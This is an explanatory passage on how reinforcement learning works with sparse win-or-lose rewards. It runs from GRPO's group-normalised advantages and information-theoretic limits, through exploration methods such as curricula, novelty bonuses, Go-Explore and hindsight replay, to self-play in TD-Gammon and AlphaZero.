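A value function for a language model would have to judge half-written answers. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a researcher's essay that describes itself as speculative, reports that value functions have tended to perform poorly there. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, manages without one. The model attempts the same question several times, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary:

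advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The mean reward is 0.25, and for rewards of 0 and 1 the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets the same advantage, so training on a correct answer reinforces its mistakes along with its good steps, as in REINFORCE.

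| Successes in 8 attempts | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

When all eight attempts have the same result, as often happens with questions the model can't yet answer, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group.

Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, work out how the expected update depends on the success rate p. Let S₁ be the average of the REINFORCE bracket over successful answers, and S₀ its average over failed ones. A success has probability p and advantage (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)). A failure has probability 1 − p and advantage −p/√(p(1 − p)). Multiplying each probability by its advantage gives the same number apart from the sign, so the expected update is

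√(p(1 − p)) × (S₁ − S₀)

The factor in front is 0.5 when the model succeeds half the time, 0.3 when it succeeds 10% of the time, and 0.1 when it succeeds 1% of the time. Without the division by the standard deviation, the factor would be p(1 − p), which falls much faster and reaches 0.01 at a success rate of 1%. The division therefore gives very hard and very easy questions more weight than if training simply raised the average success rate. Liu and colleagues regard this as a bias and in 2025 proposed a version without the division.

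Mahrooghi and colleagues warn that the factor alone doesn't determine the size of the update, because S₁ − S₀ also varies with the question and the model. But they prove that the update shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1, if answers have a limited length and each token has a limited effect.

Mahrooghi and colleagues tested the idea by training a second, smaller network to predict √(p(1 − p)) for each question, and mostly chose questions with high predictions. On a collection of over three million maths problems, five models with up to 7 billion parameters ended 2.7 to 4.3 percentage points more accurate than with ordinary GRPO, and they matched its final accuracy in 28% to 64% fewer updates. Another method, which aimed for a particular success rate, did worse than ordinary GRPO on four of the five models. In the one run they examined closely, this method kept the average reward nearer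 to 0.5 but produced more groups with identical results. They point out that a mixture of very easy and very hard questions can also give an average of 0.5. The experiment supports choosing questions of middling difficulty, but it can't show how much of the benefit comes from larger updates and how much from fewer wasted groups.

### At most one bit per episode

A win-or-lose result carries at most one bit of information on average, however the algorithm distributes the credit, and much less when one outcome is rare. If wins occur 1% of the time, each win carries 6.6 bits but each loss carries only about 0.01, so the average is 0.08 bits per result.

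Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) shows why policy gradients can't get around this limit. Their update is the REINFORCE bracket multiplied by the advantage. The bracket depends only on what the policy did, which is information the learner already has, so anything new about the task has to come through the advantage. If the advantage can take only two values, an episode supplies at most one bit, however long it is and however large the network. Thinking Machines estimates that ordinary training on text, where the model predicts every token, supplies around one bit per token, or about a thousand times as much for a thousand-token answer.

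Thinking Machines used this argument to predict that reinforcement learning would need very little room to store what the model learns. It trained Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, so the results could carry at most about 320,000 bits. Training an add-on with only 3 million parameters worked as well as training the whole model. This fits the prediction, although the experiment didn't measure how many bits the model absorbed.

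The bound sets a minimum number of episodes but is a poor guide to how many a particular algorithm will need. Suppose a task has 99 decisions, each with one right answer out of two, and the learner starts with no information about which answers are right. There are 2⁹⁹ possible answer keys, so identifying the correct one takes 99 bits, and therefore at least 99 results. At 0.08 bits per result, it takes more than 1,200. Prior knowledge can greatly reduce this minimum. A learner that starts with the information that the same answer is right every time needs only one bit. A noisy algorithm, however, can need far more episodes than the minimum. REINFORCE needed thousands just to find the right direction for one step in the long corridor.

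This helps to explain how language models can improve quickly from so little information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* compares the information per token in reinforcement learning and in text prediction. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* agrees that reinforcement learning provides far fewer bits, but argues that all of them concern success at the task. Most of what a model learns by predicting text has little to do with that task. A model that has already learned from a vast amount of text may need only a small, precise change. The essay says that performance often improves noticeably within ten updates, and that the shortage of bits matters much more when a program learns a game from scratch.

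Ten updates can also involve thousands of results. Thinking Machines notes that each update of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model trained on whether its answers were right or wrong, used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. Ten such updates cover 5,120 attempts, which could supply thousands of bits of information.

A weaker argument in the essay is that training a model to imitate its own successful answers works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation gives feedback on every token. The model wrote those tokens itself, so the only outside information is whether each answer succeeded, which is still at most one bit per answer. REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline also imitates newly generated successes and ignores failures. The difference in performance may therefore come from learning from failures too, not from how well the bits are aimed.

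Thinking Machines adds that the limit may apply only to policy gradients. A program can learn more from each episode if it also learns to predict what it will observe, or if it searches ahead through possible moves, as AlphaGo did.

### Longer sequences

*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) tests how well several algorithms learn as more decisions share one result. Kaddour trained a small network of the type used in language models to reverse strings made up of two different symbols. The network received a reward only if every symbol was correct. A random guess succeeds once in 128 attempts for strings of 7 symbols, and once in 1,024 for strings of 10.

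The comparison included GRPO, PPO and Kaddour's own method, Target Policy Optimization (TPO). TPO starts from the same standardised rewards as GRPO but uses them to set a target probability for each attempt. It multiplies each attempt's current probability by e raised to the power of its standardised reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. In the group with two successes in eight, if every attempt starts with a 12.5% probability within the group, the target is 38.5% for each success and 3.8% for each failure. Training moves the policy towards these targets and stops changing it once it reaches them, whereas GRPO has no such stopping point.

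GRPO and TPO made eight attempts at each of 100 strings in every round of training. PPO made one attempt per string, so Kaddour ran a second comparison that gave PPO as many total attempts as the other two.

| Strings with at least one mistake | 7 symbols | 8 symbols | 9 symbols | 10 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, same number of strings | 14.5% | 27.6% | 30.0% | 50.4% |
| PPO, same number of strings | 12.0% | 26.3% | 90.6% | over 95% |
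| TPO, same number of strings | 6.9% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| GRPO, same number of attempts | 9.6% | 23.2% | 36.2% | 48.7% |
| PPO, same number of attempts | 38.6% | 62.1% | 66.2% | over 95% |
| TPO, same number of attempts | 1.8% | 2.8% | 5.3% | 19.0% |

Some increase is inevitable, since a longer string gives more chances for a mistake. But if GRPO had had the same accuracy per symbol on the 10-symbol strings as on the 7-symbol ones, its error would have risen only from 14.5% to about 20%. It rose to 50.4%, and the rest of the increase reflects poorer learning.

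TPO did best at every length, probably in part because it learns more from rare successes. For a simpler task with one right answer out of ten, Kaddour calculated how much weight each method gives to a question that the policy gets right 10% of the time. TPO gives it a weight of 0.73 and GRPO gives it 0.33, compared with 1 for training with the correct answer.

Kaddour designed TPO, the winning method, and the exact figures need some caution. TPO's error on the longest strings was 7.4% in one comparison and 19.0% in the other, although it had 800 attempts per round in both. GRPO was very sensitive to its settings. In a separate test with 8-symbol strings and 32 attempts at each, its final error was 4.3% with one pass of training on each batch of attempts, 37.6% with two passes and 1.1% with sixteen. TPO's error stayed below 2.3% throughout. Tuning may therefore explain part of GRPO's trouble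 with longer strings.

Ten symbols is also very short compared with a language model's answer, which can run to thousands of tokens. But Kaddour also compared GRPO and TPO on two language models, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters. On grade-school maths, the two methods finished with similar accuracy, around 85% to 87%. On puzzles about colouring the points of a network, the larger model's score stayed near zero for 300 updates with GRPO but reached about 0.96 out of 1 with TPO.

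## Getting the first win

REINFORCE, GRPO and temporal-difference learning all learn from differences between results, so they have nothing to learn from when a policy loses every episode. Subtracting a baseline doesn't help, because the expected result equals the actual one. Scoring a loss as −1 instead of 0 doesn't help either, because the baseline also falls to −1.

A program can learn without winning if some of its failures are better than others. The program riding Randløv's bicycle received only punishments, but it fell later on some rides than on others, and later punishments counted for less. When all failures score the same, the program has to find a success some other way, which researchers call the *exploration problem*.

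Suppose a lock opens after 20 correct choices between left and right, with no sign of progress before the last one. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences, so random guessing takes about a million attempts on average, and there is a 37% chance that the lock will still be shut after that many. Never repeating a failed sequence only halves the average, while each extra choice doubles it. With 40 choices, random guessing takes about a trillion attempts on average.

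Wins can be more common than that and still be too rare to be useful. Suppose a language model answers a question correctly 0.1% of the time and trains on groups of 16 attempts. The chance that a group contains a win is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%, so it takes on average 63 groups, or about 1,000 attempts, to get one that changes the model. At a success rate of 1%, about 15% of groups contain a win, and at 10%, about 81% do. Larger groups don't reduce the number of attempts needed at the 0.1% rate, since a group of 64 is about four times as likely to contain a win but also uses four times as many attempts. When a group of 16 has one success, that answer gets an advantage of +3.87, so training reinforces it strongly.

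A reward that stays at zero can also mean that the checker is broken. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about training language models, lists the code that extracts the model's answer among the first things to check.

### Starting from someone else's win

The most direct remedy is a *demonstration*, a record of someone doing the task. One recording of a person opening the lock contains all 20 choices, and a program can copy them by supervised learning before it trains on results.

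*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* reports that demonstrations helped a video model much more on some puzzles than on others. The original model solved none of the test puzzles. After training on 10,000 solution videos for each type of puzzle, it solved 66.1% of mazes, but only 2.4% of FlowFree puzzles and 2.9% of puzzles in Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto targets. Doubling this training raised the maze score to 69.0% and barely changed the other two scores.

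This method requires someone to solve the task first. An ordinary planning program could solve these puzzles, but a designer who wants a program to solve problems nobody else can solve won't have any solutions to show it.

Another remedy is a *curriculum* that starts near the goal. Suppose someone sets the first 19 choices on the lock correctly and leaves the last to the program. A random guess then opens the lock half the time. Once the program has learned the last choice, it starts with 18 correct choices and learns the 19th, and so on. Each stage takes two attempts on average, so the whole lock takes about 40 attempts instead of a million, provided the program remembers each choice once it has worked.

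Nobody can set the first 19 choices without knowing the code, but many physical tasks are easy to start near the end, for example with a key already in its keyhole. In 2017, Florensa and colleagues proposed a way to automate this. Their method starts at the goal, makes random moves away from it to find new starting points, and keeps the points from which the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. It needs a simulator or machine that can start from any of these points, and a task in which the program can get back to the goal after moving away from it.

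A demonstration can supply the starting points too. In 2018, Salimans and Chen of OpenAI used a single recorded game of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player scores no points until they cross a room of ladders, ropes and gaps to reach a key. A 2015 DeepMind program that matched or beat people at many other Atari games scored zero on it. Salimans and Chen started their program near the end of the recording and moved the starting point back whenever the program could match the human's score from there. It eventually played from the beginning and scored 74,500 points. The method works only if the game can be saved and reloaded at any moment, which is rarely possible outside a simulator.

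### Rewarding new places

A program without a demonstration can explore using a *novelty bonus*, an extra reward for reaching states it has rarely visited. A common choice is β/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to state s so far, including the current one, and β sets the size of the bonus. The first visit earns β and the hundredth earns a tenth of that, so the program gradually has less incentive to return to familiar states.

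In a video game the exact same screen may never appear twice, so the program has to estimate how familiar a screen is. Bellemare and colleagues did this in 2016 with a model that predicts the screen's pixels. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has 24 rooms. Their program reached 15 of them with a bonus for unfamiliar screens, and two without it.

The bonus helps because new rooms in this game tend to lie on the way to more points. On the lock it would be almost useless because every untried sequence is equally new, so it could only help the program avoid repeats. Novelty can also distract the program. In 2018 Burda and colleagues put a virtual television in a maze and let their program change the channel at random. Their bonus rewarded observations that were hard to predict, and the television slowed learning considerably. A novelty bonus is a form of reward shaping, but it usually lacks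 the potential form that would guarantee the same best policy. If the bonus shrinks with every visit, it does less harm as training goes on.

Ecoffet and colleagues introduced Go-Explore in 2019 to fix two other weaknesses of these bonuses. A program may use up the bonuses near a promising place, wander off and have no reason to return. Even if it tries to return, its random exploratory moves can take it off course. If the place is 100 steps away and each step has a 1 in 20 chance of going wrong, the chance of a perfect return is only 0.6%.

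Go-Explore therefore returns to a point it has already reached before exploring further. It groups similar screens together and keeps an archive with one saved game for each group. It repeatedly picks a saved game, favouring those it has rarely picked before, reloads it and makes random moves from there. When it reaches a new kind of screen, it adds a saved game to the archive, and when it finds a better route to a known kind, it replaces the old one. This produces a sequence of moves that scores well only if the game responds identically every time. In a second phase, the program uses this sequence as a demonstration to learn a policy that can cope with random variation. Training starts near the end of the demonstration, as it did for Salimans and Chen.

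This policy scored over 43,000 points on average on Montezuma's Revenge, nearly four times the previous best for a program without demonstrations. When the archive also used hand-written information about the game, such as the player's position and number of keys, the average rose to over 650,000. The main drawback is again that the method needs to reload saved games. A later version removed this requirement by learning to travel back to chosen places, but the program then had to learn the journeys as well. The designer also has to choose which screens count as similar. The archive misses important differences if the groups are too broad and fills up with near-copies if they are too narrow.

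### Learning from where a failure ended

If a robot tries to push a block to one spot and the block stops at another, the same movements would have succeeded had the second spot been the target. *Hindsight experience replay*, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses this fact to learn from failed attempts. The policy takes both the goal and the current state as input. After a failure, the method stores the attempt a second time, with the goal changed to a state that the program actually reached and the reward recalculated. The program can then learn from this success and gradually work out how to reach other goals.

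Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrated this with a row of n bits, each 0 or 1. The program is given the row and a target row, and each action flips one bit. With an ordinary value-learning method, it could solve the task only up to about 13 bits. With relabelling, it could solve it for 50 bits, which allow about a quadrillion possible rows.

Relabelling wouldn't open the 20-choice lock, even though the problem looks similar. After a failed attempt, the program could learn how to enter the same sequence again, but that wouldn't help it find the secret code. The bit-flipping program can see its target and only has to learn how to reach it. Relabelling also makes little sense unless the goal is one of many similar states. For example, a chess program that relabelled its losses as successes would learn to reach lost positions.

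In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) found that a program could learn hard tasks by always pursuing the same distant goal. They gave it one example of the finished state and no rewards. The tasks were to navigate a spiral maze and to use a simulated robot arm to put a lid on a box, move a block to another bin and insert a peg into a hole. To check how hard these were, they first tried a policy that moves at random, which never succeeded in 600,000 episodes on each robot task or 400,000 on the maze.

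| Task | Random policy | Average attempts before the first success |
|---|---|---|
| Lid on box | No success in 600,000 | 3,197 |
| Spiral maze | No success in 400,000 | 11,724 |
| Block to other bin | No success in 600,000 | 9,329 |
| Peg in hole | No success in 600,000 | 15,895 |

The program uses *contrastive reinforcement learning*. One network turns each state and action into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each possible future state. Training makes the list for a state and action more similar to the lists for states that came later in the same attempt, and less similar to the lists for states drawn from elsewhere in the data. The policy then tends to choose actions whose lists are similar to the goal's. Every attempt provides examples of which states follow which actions, so the networks can learn before the first success.

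As in hindsight replay, the policy trains on many goals taken from past attempts, but it always aims for the one real goal when collecting new data. Before its first success, the robot learned to move its hand, then to push the object, and then to pick it up. Separate training runs found different solutions. On the block task, the robot learned in one run to push the block against the wall and flick it into the other bin, and in another to lift it across.

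This worked better than practising on human-chosen goals of varying difficulty. Most other methods given only the hard goal, including one with hindsight replay and one with dense rewards, rarely reached it. One that generates its own subgoals had some success on the maze.

Liu and colleagues couldn't explain why the method explores so well. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*. At first, the network represents all states nearly alike, so every state looks a bit like the goal. When the program visits a region and doesn't find the goal, training makes that region look less like the goal, and the policy moves on. After the program reaches the goal, the states along its route look more like the goal, so it takes that route again. Starting a value table with high numbers has a similar effect,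 because untried states then look better than those that have given poor results.

Bastankhah and colleagues proved the first part, the falling similarity, in a simplified setting, but the proof doesn't give a limit on how many attempts the search will take. They also reproduced the behaviour in a four-room maze and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle using a simple table instead of neural networks, so the exploration is unlikely to be a quirk of neural networks.

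The method also requires the designer to supply the goal as a single state, which works for putting a peg in a hole but not for chess, where millions of final positions count as a win. All these experiments were simulations, mostly of robot arms and mazes. When Liu and colleagues gave the program an unreachable goal in a maze, it headed towards the goal and got stuck, leaving much of the maze unexplored.

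### How pretraining helps

Language models usually get their first wins from *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict the next token across a vast amount of text. This text contains many worked solutions, so it serves partly as a huge set of demonstrations. Pretraining can make reinforcement learning possible even if the model is not yet good at the task. The next table shows what happens if a model starts with a better than even chance of getting each of the lock's 20 choices right.

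| Chance of each choice being right | Chance of all 20 being right | Groups of 16 with at least one win |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 0.0015% |
| 70% | 0.08% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 17% |
| 90% | 12% | 87% |
| 95% | 36% | 99.9% |

Raising the chance of getting each choice right from 50% to 70% makes a win more than 800 times as likely, and at 90% most groups contain at least one win. Real answers don't consist of independent choices like these, but the same compounding helps explain why a modest improvement in pretraining can make a hopeless task learnable.

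Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a task where pretraining wasn't enough to produce a first win. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, a list of the links in a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten points each. The model had to write out the path from the centre to a given end point. If it could follow a branch without mistakes, it would succeed one time in ten by picking a branch at random. But it never succeeded, which suggests that it couldn't reliably follow a branch.

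Prakash and Buvanesh tried four training methods, and the model's success rate stayed at zero with all of them. The first was a variant of GRPO. The second, VinePPO, scores each step of an answer by how much it changes the chance of success, which it estimates by completing the answer several times from before the step and several times from after it. If every completion fails, every step scores zero. The third method rewards steps that would help a separate model to succeed. They used helper models that could solve about 65% and 85% of the puzzles, so about half the steps or more got useful scores. Training still failed, and the model often ended up repeating characters or words, perhaps because the helpers worked too differently from the model being trained. The fourth method encourages a model to get at least one of several attempts right, but it became unstable when nearly every attempt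 failed.

All four methods worked on a smaller network with three branches of three points, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%. So the methods were sound, but most of them needed the model to win occasionally.

Adding easier puzzles solved the problem. When half the training set consisted of networks with five branches of five points, which the model could sometimes solve, ordinary training on results taught it to solve the large ones as well. A model trained only on the five-by-five puzzles solved about 65% of the ten-by-ten ones.

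But the easier puzzles had to require the same skills as the hard ones. With two branches of five points, the model learned to check two branches and then answer, which doesn't work when there are ten. With five branches of two points, it learned to look up the answer directly in the list and never learned to turn back from a wrong branch. In both cases it learned to solve the easy half of the training set but still failed the hard half. These results come from one small model and one artificial task, and Prakash and Buvanesh deliberately left out demonstrations, which might also have worked.

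### Choosing tasks the model sometimes solves

A designer with a large collection of questions may not know which ones are easy for a particular model, and this changes as the model improves. The second network that Mahrooghi and colleagues trained alongside the model chooses questions automatically. It compares eight random questions and usually picks the one where it predicts results will vary most. One time in five it picks at random, so that it also gets feedback on questions whose variation it may have predicted wrongly. It chooses before the model attempts anything, which avoids generating 16 useless answers.

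The benefit was less consistent on a smaller collection of about 50,000 maths questions than on the collection of three million. Accuracy was between 0.3 and 4.5 percentage points higher than with ordinary GRPO. On the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, a simpler method that keeps a record of past results for each question was more accurate, at 38.9% against 36.0%. Such records are more useful in a small collection because the same questions come up more often. Mahrooghi and colleagues tested the method only on maths. The method also has nothing to select if the model fails every question in the collection, because none of them is then of middling difficulty.

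This is close to what happened to the video model on FlowFree, where training on success alone had almost no effect. The low average success rate of 2.4% doesn't fully explain the failure, because if every puzzle had that chance of success, about a third of groups of 16 attempts would contain a win. The wins may instead have come mostly from a few easy puzzles, leaving the rest with few or none.

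*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* also used a reward that gave partial credit for how well each video kept the coloured dots in place, joined them and filled the grid. This raised success on FlowFree, but only to 7.9%. On mazes, where wins were already common, partial credit brought no advantage, with a final score of 72.2% against 72.9% for the plain win-or-lose reward.

A model that wins fairly often can still do badly with a win-or-lose reward if it has too few results to learn from. In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-14B to handle simulated customer requests to a shop, such as exchanging an order. The model has to look up the customer, the order and the product before it can change the shop's database. The win-or-lose reward was 1 if the final database was right and 0 if it wasn't. A denser reward gave credit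 for each correct change.

In each of five runs, they collected six attempts at each of eight tasks and used that same batch to make one update with each reward. They then measured the share of required database changes that the model got right on new tasks.

| Model | Average score on new tasks | Runs better than before training |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.522 | – |
| After training with the binary reward | 0.484 | 1 of 5 |
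| After training with partial credit | 0.563 | 4 of 5 |

Before training, the model already fully completed about 37% of the new tasks. But with the binary reward, about 35% of the training groups had six identical results and so contributed nothing to training. If every task had the same 37% chance of success, only about 6.5% of groups would have identical results. With partial credit, about 10% of groups did. A reward with three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) did almost as well as the full partial-credit scale.

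The size of the updates may have added to the harm. Zhou and colleagues capped each update, and every update they recorded reached the cap. The binary reward therefore moved the model about as far as the denser reward did, but based on fewer useful comparisons, so more of the movement was probably noise.

The evidence that the binary reward made the model worse is fairly weak. If an update were equally likely to help or harm, there would be about a 19% chance of at least four of the five runs getting worse. The scores were also noisy, changing by −0.04 to +0.16 when Zhou and colleagues retested four of the trained models. The comparisons in the table are safer because they use scores from the same round of tests. The gap between the two rewards is better supported, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.15. The experiment covers only the first update, so it can't show whether the model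 would have recovered with more training.

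## How millions of games build strategy

In *self-play*, a program trains by playing against current or earlier copies of itself. If draws are impossible, every game has a winner, even when both sides move at random, so the program doesn't have to search for its first win. Beating a copy that moves at random takes little skill, but a million more games can lead to better play, partly because the opponent improves whenever the program does and partly because of how much the program learns from each game.

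### TD-Gammon

The first striking success came in backgammon, where players roll dice and race their pieces around a board in opposite directions. An opponent who lands on a piece standing alone sends it back to the start. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a program whose neural network estimates each side's chances of winning the normal stake and of winning double. The program uses the network to evaluate the position after each legal move, then plays the move with the best estimate.

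The network learns by a form of temporal-difference learning in which each update also corrects the estimates for earlier positions in the game. The correction is multiplied by λ for each step back, so with λ = 0.7, a position five steps earlier gets 17% of it. Only the update after the last move uses the actual result, which takes the place of the next estimate.

The weights were random at the start, so both sides played terribly, and games often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned elementary tactics such as hitting lone pieces and playing safe, and more sophisticated ideas appeared after several tens of thousands. After 200,000 games, a network that received only the positions of the pieces played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program. Neurogammon had learned from expert games, using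 hand-made descriptions of good positions.

Tesauro puts the number of possible backgammon positions at over 10²⁰. Even if training included 20 million different positions, that would be only one in every five trillion, so the program must have applied what it learned to positions that were not in its training.

Later versions added Neurogammon's hand-made descriptions and a short search ahead. Version 2.1 lost by one point over 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion. Forty games are too few to settle who is better at a game with dice, but Robertie judged the program to be within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best players. The 200,000-game network is better evidence for learning from results because it had neither the hand-made descriptions nor the search.

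### An opponent that keeps pace

Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, argued that temporal-difference learning deserved less of the credit for TD-Gammon's success than self-play and backgammon itself. They tested this with a much cruder method. It starts with a champion network whose 3,980 weights are all zero and makes a challenger by adding small random changes to them. The two play a few games, and if the challenger wins enough of them, the champion's weights move 5% of the way towards the challenger's. After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. It is surprising that random changes worked at all, but the champion was still far below TD-Gammon's level, so the learning rule does seem to affect how well a program learns to play.

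Pollack and Blair then compared self-play with training against a fixed opponent. Against a weak opponent, the program learned quickly at first but slowed down as it began to win most games. Against a strong one, it learned very slowly until its chance of winning rose towards 50%. Self-play worked better than training against any of the fixed opponents. Pollack and Blair attribute this to self-play keeping the chance of winning near 50% throughout.

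This fits the earlier point that results carry the most information when wins and losses are equally likely. Designers who train language models have to find moderately difficult questions and replace them as the model improves. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the program, so it gets harder to beat exactly as fast as the program improves, and nobody has to adjust the difficulty.

Playing against a copy of itself also changes what the program has to learn. A trap that beats a beginner stops working once the copy can anticipate it, so the program has to find something better. Over a million games, the program therefore faces a long series of slightly different problems.

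Self-play can still go wrong. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock can learn to beat itself with paper, then with scissors, then with rock again, so each version beats the one before without playing better overall. A program can also keep playing the same few kinds of game and never learn how to handle others. Dice help prevent this in backgammon by forcing players into varied positions. A lucky roll late in a game can also reverse it, so the weaker player sometimes wins. In games without dice, designers have to add variety themselves. OpenAI Five, for instance, played about a fifth of its training games against older copies of itself.

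### The AlphaZero loop

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, without any human games. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes a loop with four steps.

First, a neural network takes the position as input and produces two outputs. One is a list of probabilities, **p**, used to propose moves. The other is a single number, v, which estimates the final result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

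Second, a procedure called *Monte Carlo tree search* improves on the proposals by trying out continuations. In training, AlphaZero runs 800 of these simulations before each move. At each position s in a simulation, it follows the move a with the highest score, which Wu, Guei and colleagues (2023), in *MiniZero*, write in essentially this form:

Q(s,a) + k × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average value the search has found after that move, and P(s,a) is the probability the network gave it. N(s,a) counts how often the search has tried the move, N(s) is the total for all moves from that position, and k is a constant. The second part of the score is a bonus for moves that the network rated as probable but the search has rarely tried. A move's bonus shrinks as the search tries it more often, so the search gradually concentrates on moves with high average values. When a simulation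 reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the search includes this estimate in the averages for the moves that led there. If the game ends during a simulation, the search uses the exact result under the rules instead.

Suppose there are three legal moves, k is 1, and each move's value stays fixed during the search. In a real search, the values would change with depth.

| Move | Network's proposal | Value found by the search | Visits out of 800 | Share of visits |
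|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.0 | 80 | 10% |
| B | 30% | 0.2 | 715 | 89% |
| C | 10% | −0.3 | 5 | 1% |

The network ranked A above B, but the search found that B was slightly better and made most of its visits there. During training, AlphaZero can pick a move at random, with probability proportional to the number of visits it received, which keeps the games varied.

Third, when the game ends, the rules determine who won. Every position in the game then gets a label z, which is −1 if the player to move went on to lose, 0 if the game was drawn and +1 if that player went on to win. A decisive game therefore supplies examples of both winning and losing positions.

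Fourth, training adjusts the network to reduce the loss function

l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

where **π** is the list of visit shares from the search and θ stands for the network's weights.

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. If v is 0.1, the error is 0.81 if the program goes on to win and 1.21 if it loses. Over many games, the estimate with the smallest average error is the average result. For positions that lead to a win 60% of the time and a loss 40%, the best v is 0.2.

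The second term measures how far the network's proposed probabilities are from the search's visit shares. It multiplies the logarithm of each proposed probability by that move's share of the visits, adds the results and reverses the sign. In the example above, it comes to 1.14. If the probabilities matched the visit shares exactly, the term would fall to 0.36, its minimum for those visits.

The last term is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by a small constant c. It discourages large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games. The updated network then plays the next games, and the loop repeats.

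### What each game teaches

REINFORCE treats all the moves in a lost game alike, including the good ones. AlphaZero can make a good move more likely even after a loss, because the term that trains its move proposals doesn't include the result z. That term shifts the proposals for each position towards the moves the search favoured there. In effect, the search turns the task into supervised learning, with a target for every move.

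Those targets are useful only if they are better than the network's own proposals. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), which introduced AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo Zero, reports that the search usually picks much stronger moves than the network alone. Wu and colleagues point out that this isn't guaranteed unless the search tries every available move. Suppose the example above had a brilliant fourth move, but the network gave it a probability of only 0.1%. Before its first visit, its score would be at most 0.001 × √800, or about 0.03, while the other three moves would score about 0.21. The search would never try it, and training would push its probability even lower. To reduce this risk, AlphaZero adds random noise to the proposals at the start of each search.

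The value estimates carry results backwards through the game. At the start of training, these estimates are useless. But if checkmate is one move away, the search can find it and get a score of +1 from the rules. The network then learns to play that checkmate and to give a high value to positions where it is available. A search that starts a few moves earlier can then aim for those positions without having to reach the end of the game. Repeating this gradually extends accurate estimates towards the opening. Repetition can produce sophisticated play partly because each round of search uses what the network learned from earlier rounds.

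The same dependence can spread errors. If the network wrongly gives some kind of position a high value, the search will favour moves that lead to it, and training will teach the network to copy those choices. The correction has to come from the results of actual games, which requires the program to play such positions often enough.

Chess positions rarely recur after the opening, so the network has to respond to features that many positions share. When it learns from one game that an exposed king is dangerous, its estimates also change for many other positions with exposed kings.

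### Forty-four million games of chess

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), an early version of the AlphaZero paper, reports 44 million training games in chess, 24 million in shogi and 21 million in Go. The 2018 version gives the same figures for chess and shogi but reports a much longer run for Go, with 140 million games, as Yamashita noted on a mailing list for Go programmers.

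| Game | Training games | Training time | Opponent | AlphaZero's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | Won 91.2% |
| Go, 2017 version | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero | Won 60 of 100 |
| Go, 2018 version | 140 million | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero | Won 61% |

Stockfish and Elmo had each won a world computer championship. The training times are short only because 5,000 specialised processors generated the games, at about 1,360 chess games a second. A person playing ten games a day would need 12,000 years to play as many chess games as the training used.

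AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 in its 2017 match against Stockfish, but the Chess Programming Wiki notes complaints about the playing conditions and a possible hardware advantage. The 2018 match addressed much of this criticism. Each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, instead of a fixed minute per move. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong library of openings, and it beat the original opponent even with a tenth of the thinking time. Comparing hardware remains difficult because the programs are designed for different kinds of processor. But AlphaZero can't have won by examining more positions, since it examined about 60,000 a second against Stockfish's 60 million.

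### What the programs discovered, and when

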